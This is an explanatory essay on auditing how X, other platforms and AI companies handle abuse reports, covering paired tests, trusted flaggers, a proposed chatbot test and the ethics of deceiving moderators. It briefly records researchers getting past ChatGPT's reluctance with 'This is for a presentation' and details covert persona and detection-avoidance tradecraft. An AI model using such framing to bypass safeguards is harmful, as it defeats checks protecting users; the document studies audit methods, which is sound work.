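The clearest paired audit so far comes from the University of Michigan. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether X treats a fake nude differently when the victim reports it as a copyright violation. The team released the study as a preprint in 2024 and published it in October 2025 at CSCW, a conference on social computing.

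X had a form for each kind of complaint, but the two kinds had different legal requirements. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US federal law, requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice. When the team ran its test, no federal law required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, so X handled those reports under its own policy alone.

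The researchers used an image generator to make nude pictures of five invented women and checked that the faces matched no real person. They opened ten X accounts with no biography or profile photo and had them follow popular accounts about cooking, sport, photography and pets. Each account posted all five pictures with the same hashtags, for a total of 50 posts.

The team then waited at least ten days, in case X found the images by itself. Five more accounts, one for each invented woman, reported the 25 posts on five of the original accounts as non-consensual nudity. A week later, they reported the 25 posts on the other five as copyright infringement.

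X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours. The fastest removal took about 13 hours and the average was 20.3 hours. X removed none of the 25 images in the nudity group during the 21 days the team watched them.

X also temporarily suspended all five accounts in the copyright group. The five in the nudity group received no penalty or message, although X's policy called for immediately and permanently suspending anyone who originally posts such an image. The researchers could see this because they owned the accounts.

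The copyright route has a serious drawback for victims. X emailed each suspended account the full complaint, which has to include the reporter's name and street address. The researchers had used random addresses, but a real victim could have revealed her home address to her abuser. She also has to own the copyright, which she may not if somebody else took the photo.

Qiwei and colleagues conclude that X responds to legal pressure and neglects a policy that nobody outside the company enforces. They called for a federal law on intimate images, and the Take It Down Act has since created one, so their result no longer shows how X would treat the nudity reports. Repeating that half of the test would help check their explanation. If X now removes the images within the law's 48-hour limit, the law is a plausible reason, although X may have changed in other ways since 2024.

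### How well the two groups matched

The pictures were identical and the accounts nearly so, but the reports differed in timing, wording and the facts they contained.

The week's delay between the nudity reports and the copyright reports probably made little difference. The nudity reports were still open when X dealt with the copyright reports in about a day, so a staff shortage when the nudity reports arrived probably doesn't explain why X hadn't resolved them. X also removed a picture from one account but left the same picture on another, where the same invented woman had already reported it.

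The difference in wording matters more. The nudity message stated in three short sentences that the picture showed the sender, that she did not consent and that X should remove it. The copyright message began similarly but continued as a formal legal notice, with a statement under penalty of perjury. In a trial run, a short copyright message failed and X asked for more information. The 100 percent removal rate therefore applies to people who know how to write a full notice, or who keep trying until they write one.

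The team did not test a longer message for the nudity reports, so one might have helped there too. However, X did not ask for more information about those reports, although it had asked for more about the short copyright notice.

The differences between the two forms may be the most serious problem. Both required a name, an email address, a description, a link and a signature. The copyright form also required a street address, a link to the original picture and a legal acknowledgement, while the nudity form required official identification. Qiwei and colleagues explain how they chose the addresses and job titles, but not what identification they supplied for the fictitious women. If X set the nudity reports aside because the identification was missing or unconvincing, the result would reflect its identity check more than its respect for the law.

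X may have found the copyright claims easier to verify as well as riskier to ignore. The link to the original lets a reviewer compare the two pictures in seconds. But a reviewer cannot tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed to its publication, and X has allowed consensual adult content since 2024.

The test is strong evidence that a victim who could use the copyright form in 2024 had a far better chance of getting a picture removed, but weaker evidence that the law was the reason. A third group of reports, sent through the nudity form with a message as long and formal as the copyright notice, would have helped to show whether the notice's length and formality contributed to the difference.

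The 25 removals may also reflect only about five decisions. The researchers reported each post separately so that X would review each one independently, but X removed all the copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other. A tester who wants 25 independent decisions needs reports that a reviewer would not group together.

### Ordinary users and trusted flaggers

Testers have compared different senders more often than different reporting forms. A trusted flagger is an organisation whose reports a platform handles with priority, usually through a channel closed to the public. Tests in Germany and across the EU have measured how much this status helps.

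The German tests came first. *Löschung rechtswidriger Hassbeiträge bei Facebook, YouTube und Twitter* (2016) describes a test by jugendschutz.net, an organisation that works to protect young people online. In July and August 2016, its staff found 622 posts that broke German criminal law, mostly by inciting hatred or displaying banned symbols, and reported them as ordinary users. A week later, they re-reported any posts still online, this time as a trusted flagger, which only YouTube and Twitter allowed. Finally, they emailed the remaining cases to the companies. They repeated the test with 540 posts in early 2017 and described it in a report of the same title (jugendschutz.net, 2017).

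The table shows the share of all reported posts that each step removed or blocked in Germany.

| Platform and year | Ordinary user | Trusted flagger | Direct email | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2016 | 46% | Not available | 45% | 91% |
| Facebook, 2017 | 39% | Not available | 54% | 93% |
| YouTube, 2016 | 10% | 35% | 53% | 98% |
| YouTube, 2017 | 90% | 7% | 3% | 100% |
| Twitter, 2016 | 1% | 75% | 6% | 82% |
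| Twitter, 2017 | 1% | 63% | 36% | 100% |

Twitter left almost every post online when an ordinary user reported it, then removed most of the same posts when a trusted flagger reported them, so it could not easily argue that it had considered the posts acceptable.

One weakness of this design is that the trusted flagger's report always came second, so some posts may have come down because they had been reported twice. The testers could have checked this by reporting half of the remaining posts to Twitter again from another ordinary account. If those posts had stayed online, a second report alone would not have explained the removals.

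Such findings can go out of date quickly. YouTube's removal rate for content reported by ordinary users rose from 10 to 90 percent in about six months, so trusted flaggers' reports could have only a slightly higher rate. jugendschutz.net had given the companies its first results in the meantime, so the test may have contributed to the improvement.

Trusted flaggers still had an advantage in some cases. jugendschutz.net's *Fact sheet No. 9*, from a European project that began in 2023, covers 780 reports of illegal hate speech. Platforms deleted 25 percent of the reported items after the first report, and many of the others only after jugendschutz.net used its trusted-flagger status or a direct contact.

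The European Commission used a similar sequence to check its code of conduct on hate speech, which several platforms had signed in 2016. In 2021, organisations sent 3,237 reports through public channels and 1,306 through trusted ones (European Commission, 2021). Platforms removed the reported content more often when the report came through a trusted channel, by 13.5 percentage points. In 2022, when organisations sent 2,765 public and 869 trusted reports, the gap grew to 25.4 points. The Commission thought this suggested a growing difference in how platforms treated the two kinds of report.

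The annex to the 2022 results weakens that conclusion. Organisations often used the trusted channel for posts that had stayed online after an ordinary report. This could have lowered the trusted channel's score, because the platform had already left those posts up, or raised it, because they were being reported a second time. Since the two groups contained different posts, the gap does not measure how much the sender's status helped.

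The platforms also knew roughly when the tests would take place. An interviewee told Michalon that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the testing period. This extra effort inflates a single removal rate, but it distorts a comparison between routes less, as long as the company makes the same effort on both.

### The 2025 round

The Commission ran the exercise again from 3 November to 12 December 2025, under a revised code, and now calls it "mystery shopping". INACH coordinated it and reported the removal rates for each kind of sender. A "trusted partner" is an organisation with access to a platform's special channel. This status is separate from that of a trusted flagger under EU law.

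| Platform | Ordinary user | Trusted partner |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 60.4% | 35.5% |
| Instagram | 39.2% | 17.4% |
| TikTok | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| X | about 53% | 52.6% |
| YouTube | 26.9% | No results |

On Facebook and Instagram, trusted partners had a much lower removal rate than ordinary users, which reverses the earlier pattern. INACH warns that the results are hard to compare because some organisations reported as ordinary users, some used a button for content that is illegal under the Digital Services Act, and others used the partner channels. If partners again used their channel mainly for posts that had stayed up after a first report, that could explain their low removal rate, so the results don't show that Meta now gives them less help.

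Reports sent to the wrong place may also have affected the figures. In the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), every platform tested except X classed a significant share of cases as disputed or as errors. Many of the errors seem to have come from monitors using the wrong channel. The Commission says the results are not comparable with earlier rounds, so neither the reversal at Meta nor the small fall in overall removals since 2022 is good evidence of a change in behaviour.

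Random assignment would have avoided most of this uncertainty. The organisations could have drawn lots for each post to decide whether to report it first as an ordinary user or as a trusted partner. With enough posts, the hard cases would have been spread evenly between the two groups.

### The same message from a different sender

One experiment did assign senders at random, although it concerned hacked websites. In *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues (2016) studied 486 websites infected with malware. Between December 2014 and February 2015, they warned the owners and hosting companies of about half of the sites and used the rest as a control group.

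The warnings had the same text but came from three senders: an unknown individual with a Gmail address, Delft University of Technology, and StopBadware, a well-known organisation that fought malicious software and lent the team an email account. Each warning linked to a page of advice hosted under the sender's name. The researchers then tracked the sites for 16 days.

In the larger of two waves, recipients cleaned 49 percent of the sites after a warning from the individual, 44 percent after one from the university and 48 percent after one from StopBadware. In the control group, 26 percent of the sites became clean. Warnings clearly helped, but the sender made no detectable difference. In the first wave, StopBadware's warnings had a higher cleanup rate, 81 percent against 70 and 65 percent for the others, but those groups had only 17 to 23 sites each, so the difference could be due to chance.

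The two tests varied different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the German ones. All three senders in the website experiment used ordinary email, while a trusted flagger has both a recognised name and a separate channel, which may lead to a different queue or team. The channel may provide most of the benefit. The results may also differ because the website warnings went to many separate companies and owners, while each German result describes one large platform.

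A tester at an AI company should vary the sender's name and the reporting channel separately. If a charity gets better results than a private person on the same public form, its name affects the result. If it does better only through a special address, people without that address get worse service.

### A paired test for a chatbot company

A test of one AI company should concentrate on one or two features, because nobody could reasonably send it thousands of test reports. Varying many features at once takes a much larger sample. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, wrote to website operators about a privacy fault and varied the medium, the sender and whether the message mentioned privacy, data protection law or a possible fine. Maass (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns*, lists 2,738 sites in the letter group and 1,403 in the email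 group.

The following design tests whether citing a law improves how a company handles a report, and whether using a legal form improves it further. It suits a company such as OpenAI, which lets users publish chats through shared links and accepts reports of illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act.

1. Write 20 short texts that break the company's rules and would also be illegal in the EU, such as an advertisement for counterfeit handbags from a shop that does not exist. Make four versions of each, changing only small details such as the shop's name.
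2. Paste each version into a separate chat and create a shared link. This way, the test does not depend on what the chatbot is willing to write.
3. Within each set of four, draw lots to decide which version goes into which group.

| Group | Form | Message |
|---|---|---|
| A | General | Describes the content and asks for its removal |
| B | General | The same, plus one sentence citing Article 16 |
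| C | Article 16 | The same as B |
| D | None | No report |

4. List every fact that either form requires. If one form has no field for a fact, include it in the message, so that the reviewers receive the same information in every group.
5. Send the three reports in a set on the same day, from different personas in the EU. Spread the sets over several weeks and use several accounts to publish the chats, so the company has less reason to merge the reports.
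6. Check each link after 24 hours, 48 hours, one week, 10 business days and 21 days. The person checking should not know which group it belongs to. She should try it from inside and outside the EU, because INACH found that platforms sometimes block content in one country and leave it visible elsewhere.
7. Record the messages that reach the reporters and the accounts that published the chats.

The difference between groups A and B shows the effect of citing the law, because they differ by only one sentence. The difference between B and C shows the effect of the form. Group D shows how many links the company would have disabled anyway, perhaps because its own systems found the content. If the company uses the same form for both kinds of complaint, the tester can leave out group C.

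Suppose the company disables 18 links in group C, five each in A and B, and none in D. People who found the legal form would be getting much better treatment, and citing the law on the general form would not have helped. The company could defend replying faster to a legal notice, but it would find it harder to explain why similar advertisements stayed online when its own rules prohibited them all.

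If groups A, B and C each lost about 18 links, the route would not matter much for this kind of content. If they lost no more links than group D, reporting would have had no visible effect.

To test the effect of the sender's standing instead, the tester would send the same message through the same form each time and change only the sender's name. Half of the reports would come from private individuals and half from a charity that had agreed to take part, as StopBadware did.

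A report like Doe's needs another change, because a private chat has no public link to check. *Jugendliche sicher in Social Media?* (2018) explains that jugendschutz.net could not measure how social media platforms handled reports of sexual harassment, because the harassment mostly takes place in private messages. A tester can avoid this problem by owning the reported accounts, as the Michigan team did. She would create pairs of accounts with the same history of staged misuse, have a private person report one and a charity report the other, and log in to both to see whether the company had warned or suspended either.

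## Building a test report that is realistic and harmless

Most misuse of a chatbot happens in private chats that only the company can read. This makes test reports harder to write for an AI company than for a social network, where a tester can post something and then report it. If the tester tells OpenAI that a stranger is using ChatGPT to harass her, a reviewer may find that the stranger has no account or that his chats show no sign of harassment. The reviewer would then be right to close the case, and the tester wouldn't learn how the company treats a real victim.

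A test report therefore needs to be based on something true. It should also be mild enough that nobody gets hurt if the company takes it seriously.

### Four sources of something true to report

| Source | Realism | Main risk | Cost | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer in the testers' own account | High, for a user flagging an answer | Producing dangerous text | Low | Forms, acknowledgements, replies |
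| A public item that already breaks the rules | High, because a real user made it | Reporting a creator who did nothing wrong | Medium | Removal and its speed |
| A staged violation, with testers running both accounts | Medium | Content reaching other people | High | Removal, replies, warnings and suspensions |
| A real victim's report, followed with her consent | Complete | Making her situation worse | High | What a victim has to do and what she hears |

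The first source is the easiest to use, and CCDH chose it for its 20 reports to OpenAI. In some chats its researchers wrote "This is for a presentation" to get past ChatGPT's reluctance to answer. A reviewer who opened those chats might have thought the user was working around a safeguard, and that could affect how they handled the report. A plain question that gets a bad answer makes a better test. Even then, the tester can't easily tell whether the company acted. She can ask the question again a month later, but a chatbot's answers vary and companies update their models, so a better answer may have nothing to do with her report.

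Testers have had plenty of public items to report. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025) describes an automated check of 782 custom GPTs in three areas that OpenAI's usage policies address: romance, cybersecurity and academic work. The check found that 58.7 percent broke the rules. But according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, personal accounts can no longer create GPTs, and the company plans to retire most of the existing ones on 11 December 2026. Testers will have to look instead for shared chats, characters on companion apps, or models uploaded to hosting sites.

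In December 2024, for example, the news site Futurism searched Character.AI and found characters that impersonated school shooters and their young victims. The company removed only some of them after the journalists pointed them out, according to Futurism's *Insult to Injury*. More than a year later, Futurism wrote that the problem remained. Some of the later characters may have been new, so this doesn't show that Character.AI ignored any particular report.

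With public items, the tester cannot see whether the company warned the creator, and other people may have reported the same item. To account for other people's reports, she can collect 40 items, report 20 chosen at random, and compare how many disappear from each half. She should report the rest when the comparison ends.

A staged violation takes more work, but it is the only one of the four that lets testers see both sides of a report about private chats. Doe's message to OpenAI is a useful model. *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* recounts that she forwarded one of the man's emails and described a ChatGPT "scoring system" that had given her 31.2 out of 120. In a mild version, one tester could have a chatbot write joking personality scores for a consenting colleague, then email them to her. She would report him and forward the email. A reviewer who opened his account would find the scores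 there. The testers should first check that the company's current policy clearly prohibits this, since a reviewer could reasonably ignore a joke that the rules allow.

Staged content should reach as few people as possible. Global Witness' *Appeal to the Oversight Board* describes a test in which the campaign group submitted rule-breaking adverts to Facebook, which Meta could reject before publication, and recorded whether Meta accepted them. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* describes a similar test of election adverts, in which the researchers deleted the adverts once they had the platforms' decisions, so none ran. This method tests screening, not the handling of reports, because users cannot report an advert they never see. The closest equivalent at an AI company is a shared link that the testers send only to the person who will report it.

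### Following a real victim

Testers who follow a real case don't have to invent anything. For CCDH's *Hidden Hate*, a 2022 study of Instagram, five high-profile women gave researchers access to their direct messages. About one in 15 of the more than 8,000 messages broke Instagram's rules, according to The Week's *Instagram failed to act against 90 percent of 'misogynist abuse'*. The researchers reported 253 accounts for abuse, and 227 were still active a month later. Instagram may have acted against some of those accounts in ways the researchers couldn't see, such as by sending warnings. Famous women may also get more abuse, or more attention from the company, than other users.

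Victims also do far more than fill in a form. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 13 people about reporting intimate images that others had made or shared without their consent. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), Li, who also led the Michigan audit of X, says that survivors search for the images, document them, send reports and keep checking, then start again when the images reappear elsewhere. A test in which an invented person sends a single report leaves out the rest of this work, so it will understate the burden on victims.

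For some forms, only a real victim is a suitable reporter. Google, for example, lets people report images and videos that someone else made of them with its AI tools. They must give their full legal name and pass a selfie check, and an automated system rejects files that Google's AI did not create. An invented person would fail the selfie check, and a volunteer who passed it would have to falsely claim that the image was made without their consent.

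Researchers who follow a victim's case should never ask her to delay a report or avoid a faster route for the sake of the data. If they know someone at the company who can help, they should contact that person, even though doing so ends the measurement.

### The Michigan team's precautions

The Michigan researchers wanted to know how X handles fake nudes, so they had to stage something much more serious than a joke. Li told Hindi that AI-generated images let them study the problem "without risking survivor content".

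Image generators sometimes reproduce faces from their training data, so Qiwei and colleagues searched for each face with PimEyes, a face recognition service, and with Google's and Yandex's reverse image searches. They used only pictures for which none of the three services found a match. Such a search cannot rule out a lookalike who has no photos online, but it makes the pictures much less likely to show a real person by accident.

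The team posted from new accounts and did not promote the pictures. After three weeks, the posts averaged about eight views each, with no likes or comments. The team did add popular hashtags for adult content, which made the posts more realistic but also easier for strangers to find. A tester at an AI company can usually avoid this tradeoff by using an unlisted link.

Before the main test, the team tried out several details:

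- X's menu on each post had no option for copyright complaints, so the team used web forms for both kinds of report.
- A visible watermark on the original picture made no difference to how fast X removed the copy.
- Reporting one copy of a picture did not remove another copy, whether it was on the same account or a different one.

Once a trial had also settled the wording of the copyright notice, the researchers used the same text for every report of the same kind, so that one persuasive message could not distort the result. They sent one report per post. The trial with copies was a less successful precaution because X still handled copies in batches during the main test. A small trial may not reveal what a company does with 25 reports.

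Each nudity report said "This is a photo of me", although the woman in the photo did not exist. A similar test could avoid this false statement by having a volunteer report a harmless picture of herself.

### Persona, evidence and timing

These rules apply to most test reports:

- Make the reporter an adult with an ordinary name, and search for the name and town together to check that they don't point to a real person. Avoid forms that require a sworn statement. OpenAI's *Copyright disputes* has people declare under penalty of perjury that they may act for the copyright owner, and OpenAI may pass their details to the person they report.
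- Open a new email account with a common provider a few weeks early and send some ordinary messages from it. If a form requires a street address, use an office or postbox that the testers control. A random address, like those the Michigan team used, could be somebody's home.
- Send the report from the country where the reporter is supposed to live, and make the language, time zone and phone number fit.
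- Attach what this person would have, such as a link, a dated screenshot or a forwarded email. OpenAI warns on its form that it may be unable to act without enough information. Check that the screenshot does not show the tester signed in to the account she is reporting.
- Leave at least ten days between staging the content and reporting it, as the Michigan team did. Then send the report at an hour when the reporter would be awake.
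- Send one report per persona if the budget allows. In Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, the company reserves the right to stop processing notices from people who often send clearly unfounded ones, after a warning.

OpenAI also has people confirm on its form that the information is "truthful, accurate, and complete". A covert report can describe the content accurately, but it doesn't disclose that it is a test. Testers should at least make sure everything they write about the content is true.

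### How filters can spoil a test

A report looks like spam if it comes from a week-old email address and contains a link and text that the company has already received from four other people. If a filter discards it, the tester may conclude that the company ignores victims, even though it would have read a real victim's message. To check for this, the tester can send an ordinary support question from the same address a few days earlier. If that gets no answer either, the address may be the problem.

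A company may merge identical complaints into one case, so sending the same message 20 times is risky. A tester can instead write five versions with the same facts, length and tone, and spread them evenly across the groups she wants to compare so that the groups stay alike.

A location mismatch can send a report to the wrong team. If the reporter says she lives in Dublin but connects from Toronto, the company may apply Canadian rules, ask for proof of residence or treat the message as fraud. CCDH used a VPN, but spammers may use the same VPN address. Asking a colleague in Ireland to send the report is safer.

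Staged violations are also a problem if the company can tell that the same people are behind the report and the reported account, so testers need separate devices, internet connections, phone numbers and payment cards. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister that the company tries to detect banned users who open new accounts, and promised to improve this detection. A tester who reuses a phone number after a suspension may lose the second account because of the number and wrongly credit her report. Staging a few accounts that nobody reports would help to reveal such mistakes.

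### What never to stage

Some content is too dangerous to create, even for a test that might help victims.

| Never stage | Why | Use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual material involving children, including drawings and AI images | Making or sending it can be a crime, whatever the purpose | Ask support how to report such material without attaching it, and score the answer |
| Threats of violence or suicide | The company may alert the police, who may go to a real address | Rude remarks about a volunteer's piano playing |
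| Accusations against real people | Someone innocent may lose an account or a reputation | A complaint about an account the testers own |
| Working instructions for serious harm | Somebody could follow them | A chatbot offering to write a student's graded essay, if the company prohibits that |

Even a vague threat in a test report could lead a company to alert the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account belonging to the person who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but did not alert the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible, because users may not mention a target, a method or a time. She said the company would now refer the same account to the police.

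The report needs the same care as the staged chats. Doe told OpenAI that her stalker was becoming "more extreme and unpredictable". A tester who copied that phrase could cause an emergency response even if the chats were harmless.

A test report that identifies a user by email address can easily accuse a real person by accident. If a tester makes up an address for her imaginary stalker, it may belong to someone, and the company may suspend that person's account. She should use only addresses that her team has registered.

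These substitutes limit what a test can show. A reviewer may rightly give a complaint about piano playing low priority, so a slow answer is weak evidence of how the company treats death threats. To learn how it handles the most serious reports, researchers have to follow real cases or work with an authority that can see the company's records.

### A staged impersonation from start to finish

JanitorAI, a site where users create and chat with characters, bans characters that recreate real private individuals, and the ban covers photographs and AI-generated likenesses. This rule is a good model for a mild test. Suppose another company has a similar rule, with no exception for people who agree to be copied, and promises to acknowledge every report and tell the reporter what it decided. This second company and the people and results below are invented.

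Judith Amsel teaches piano in Leeds and has no public connection to the research team. She agrees in writing to let a tester, Tom, make a character of her, and she chooses the photo. On 18 January 2027 Tom creates "Judith the Piano Teacher" as an unlisted character, which people can open only with the link. It uses her name and photo, claims to be her and tells users that they needn't practise their scales. Tom sends her the link on 1 February, and she reports the character the next morning from her own laptop:

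> There is a character on your site that copies me. It uses my name and photo and says that it is me. I was sent the link yesterday and have put it in the box above, with a screenshot. I teach piano in Leeds, and the picture shows the green metronome in my teaching room. The character tells people they don't need to practise scales, which is not what I teach. I am not a celebrity. Please take it down and let me know what you decide.
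>
> Judith Amsel

Every statement in her report is true, including the one about how she received the link. She doesn't say that Tom made the character without her permission, although a reviewer will probably assume it. The green metronome distinguishes her report from the team's others.

Tom and Judith check the link and their inboxes at set times over the next 21 days. By the end, their log looks like this:

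| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report | Impersonation 07, sent 2 February 2027 at 10:14 from Leeds |
| Route | Web form, logged out, category "Impersonation" |
| Promises | Acknowledge the report; tell the reporter the decision (page saved 2 February) |
| Time limits, set by the testers | 24 hours; 21 days |
| Evidence sent | Link and one screenshot |
| Unique detail | Green metronome |
| Messages to Judith | 2 February, 10:15: receipt with case number. Nothing since, spam folder included |
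| Messages to Tom | 5 February, 16:40: character removed for impersonation, no suspension |
| Link | Working on 3 and 4 February; dead on 9, 16 and 23 February |
| Score | Acknowledgement: kept. Decision sent to reporter: broken within the testers' limit |

The company acted within about three days but never told Judith. Only the notice to Tom gave the reason.

On 23 February, Judith replies to the receipt:

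> I am withdrawing the report I sent on 2 February under this case number. It was part of a test of how companies handle reports. A colleague made the character with my agreement, and nobody was harmed. Please close the case and take no further action against his account. We will not put the character back. You can reach the research team at the address below.

If the team still has other reports open with the company, this message would reveal them as tests. In that case, Judith can write only that she is withdrawing her report and needs no further help. The team can explain the test once the last report closes.

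The team should also decide in advance when to stop early. Judith would send the full message immediately if the company said it was contacting the police, asked her to sign a statement she could not truthfully sign, or started investigating someone outside the team.

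## The ethics of deceiving the people who handle reports

In the invented example, whoever removed the copy of Judith Amsel spent working time on a problem that did not exist, and had never agreed to take part in a study. One report does little harm, but eighty reports about fake nudes could do much more, and some of that harm would fall on people who have no say in how the company handles reports.

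### Who can be harmed

- Reviewers have to look at what testers send. Anyone at X who opened the Michigan team's reports saw a nude picture and a plea to remove it, and could not know that the woman was invented.
- Real victims may wait longer while staff deal with the test. Critics make the same complaint about covert calls to doctors, which can take time from patients. *Secret shopper studies* advises researchers to keep the script short and never book a real appointment.
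- A test can draw in a stranger, for example if an email goes to the wrong address or a made-up name belongs to someone.
- Staff can take the blame for rules they did not write, such as the three-call limit at one Wage and Hour Division office.

### The case for not asking first

A company that knows which reports are tests can treat them better than other reports. Even knowing the test dates may be enough, as in the European Commission's hate speech tests.

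On 28 April 2011, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced plans for a study that could have measured this effect (Fiegl, 2011, *Why HHS abandoned "mystery shopper" study*). Callers posing as patients would phone more than 4,000 medical practices in nine states twice, claiming to have private insurance in one call and public insurance in the other. They would then phone 465 of the practices again, explain that they were doing a study, and ask whether the practice took new patients. Comparing the answers could have shown how much an announced survey misses.

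The New York Times reported the plan on its front page on 27 June, and Republicans in Congress accused the administration of trying to "spy on" doctors. The department dropped the study the next day without making any of the calls. Officials said they were responding to public comments, not political pressure.

One objection concerned the script, in which a caller would describe a fever and a cough that brought up blood, then try to get an appointment. Glen Stream, president-elect of the American Academy of Family Physicians, said a receptionist would probably send that caller to urgent care. The test might have recorded that good advice as a refusal. Stream also thought the department could simply ask doctors which patients they accept.

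Rhodes and Miller (2012) defend this kind of research. They accept that consent protects people from risks they have not chosen, but they treat scientific validity as an ethical requirement too, because only useful knowledge can justify imposing a risk on anyone. They conclude that researchers may do without consent if the risk and burden are minimal, the data stay confidential and the results are likely to be valuable to society. The need for consent grows as researchers interact more with the people they study. By that standard, submitting a single web form is easy to defend, while an hour-long conversation with a support agent about an invented stalker is much harder.

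Their reasoning also counts against careless tests. CCDH's 20 reports may have taken OpenAI's staff as much time as a test that gave a clearer result would have.

Rhodes has compared the secrecy with blinding in drug trials, according to Penn Medicine. The comparison is imperfect because moderators have not agreed to the test, whereas patients in a blinded trial agree not to know which drug they are taking.

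Researchers can tell people that they will be tested without revealing the details. For *Do community pharmacies unnecessarily recommend oral emergency contraception?*, researchers in Germany wrote to pharmacies in June 2024 that mystery calls would take place during the year. They did not give a date or describe the scenario, and pharmacies could not opt out. For *Community pharmacists' history taking practice in responding to acute uncomplicated cystitis*, researchers in Sudan went further and obtained pharmacists' written consent two months before the covert visits, but did not explain how they would assess the pharmacists.

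A tester could tell an AI company that she will send some test reports over the next 12 months. The company might improve its service for the whole year to be safe, which would spoil the measurement but help everyone who reported something real. A short testing period has no such advantage, because the company can go back to its old habits afterwards.

### What research ethics rules require

American universities send plans for research on people to an institutional review board, a committee that can approve a study, change it or reject it. The federal rules appear in HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). Some harmless behavioural studies are exempt from most of them, but a study in this group that deceives people qualifies only if they have agreed beforehand to be misled. For other studies, a board may waive consent on these conditions:

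1. The research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
2. The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
3. If they use information that identifies people, they could not practicably do the research without it.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
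5. Whenever appropriate, the researchers give the subjects relevant information afterwards. This is called debriefing.

Ethics boards have waived consent for studies that deceive their subjects. *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India* describes a study in which actors visited doctors posing as patients. Ethics committees in Montreal and Delhi waived the requirement for the doctors' consent because the risk was minimal and asking for consent could have given the actors away.

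Some moderators at AI companies look at violent and sexual material every day. If minimal risk is measured against a person's own ordinary life, a tester might argue that showing these moderators one more ugly picture poses only minimal risk. That argument would allow the most disturbing tests on the people who already see the worst material. A fairer standard is what someone outside the job would meet in an ordinary day.

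The second condition rules out a covert test when an open method would work. For example, a tester can check whether a form exists and how many fields it has without using a false name.

These conditions protect the subjects of the research, who do not include a victim whose report waits while staff handle a test. *Do black lives matter to employers?*, a study that tested employers for discrimination without their knowledge, argues that a deceptive study must also do minimal harm to people outside it.

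### When a review board finds no human subject

The federal rules define a human subject as a living individual "about whom" a researcher obtains information. Someone who reports a picture to X and checks whether it disappears learns about X but not who handled the report. A review board may therefore decide that the study has no human subjects and is outside its remit. Boards at Michigan, Princeton and Minnesota all reached this conclusion about covert tests, two of which ended with public apologies.

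The Minnesota case began in August 2020, when researchers used anonymous Gmail addresses to send patches (proposed code changes) to the developers of Linux, the open-source operating system. The researchers put deliberate flaws in three patches to see whether reviewers would notice. The developers accepted none of the three.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted a paper about the test. When the researchers posted the abstract in November, other specialists objected. Linderud and Torres-Arias, in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, told the conference that the developers were human subjects and already had too much work. They also warned that developers might stop trusting academics.

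Only then did the researchers consult their university's board, which found that the study involved no human subjects. The conference kept the paper. In April 2021 the same group sent more patches, which were of poor quality but this time sent in good faith, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, then banned all future contributions from the university (PC Gamer, *Research scandal sees Linux Kernel ban 'all future contributions'*), and developers had to recheck 435 earlier ones (Tom's Hardware, *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*). The researchers withdrew the paper.

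That May, the conference published its own investigation (IEEE S&P, 2021), which found that the board had received too little detail about the experiment. The conference's committee could not agree on whether the study counted as human-subjects research, but it agreed that the researchers had violated the autonomy of people affected by the study. It also believed that an experiment on a simulated project would have taught the researchers as much with far less risk. The results did not answer the study's question well, because the developers had rejected the patches for various reasons, not necessarily because of the planted flaws. The conference set up an ethics committee that can reject a paper even if a university board has cleared it.

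Some people thought the critics were overreacting. In the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader said that his employer sends staff fake phishing emails without asking them. Another replied that somebody senior approves those emails, and that staff have usually accepted the system's terms of use. René Mayrhofer, who had signed the letter to the conference, argued that wasting people's time without their consent is a harm in itself. The reply about phishing seems right. Moderators at AI companies are in the same position as the Linux developers unless their company has agreed to the test, as some companies might for tests of serious incidents.

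The second apology came from Princeton, whose researchers were studying, with colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands, how websites respond when people request their personal data under European or Californian privacy law. Princeton explains that software looked for the right email address for each site. If an address was fairly likely to be right, the software sent it a message describing the study. If the address was more likely to be right, the software sent one or several messages that imitated inquiries from ordinary users.

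The emails in Princeton's privacy study asked for an answer within 45 days, and some recipients feared an investigation or a lawsuit, according to MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*. The team stopped sending them on 15 December 2021. Jonathan Mayer, who led the study, apologised and said he was "dismayed" that the emails came across as legal threats. The researchers told recipients to disregard the emails and had deleted every response by 31 December, so the recipients' work produced no findings about privacy law.

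The researchers knew of no bad consequence for a website that did not reply, but recipients could not know that. In *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya also raised the concern that the study may have made it harder for real people to use their rights.

A review board's ruling that a study has no human subjects is weak evidence that the study is harmless, because the board has decided only that its rules do not apply. Many testers have no board. The federal rules cover research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, so they don't usually cover privately funded campaign groups. Such a group can ask a former moderator, a victim support worker and a research ethicist to read the plan before it sends anything.

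### The Michigan team's argument

Qiwei and colleagues wrote that researchers cannot obtain informed consent for an audit, so they should not audit everything. Their own review board ruled that the study was "not regulated", and they took this as a sign that researchers cannot rely on boards alone for ethical guidance.

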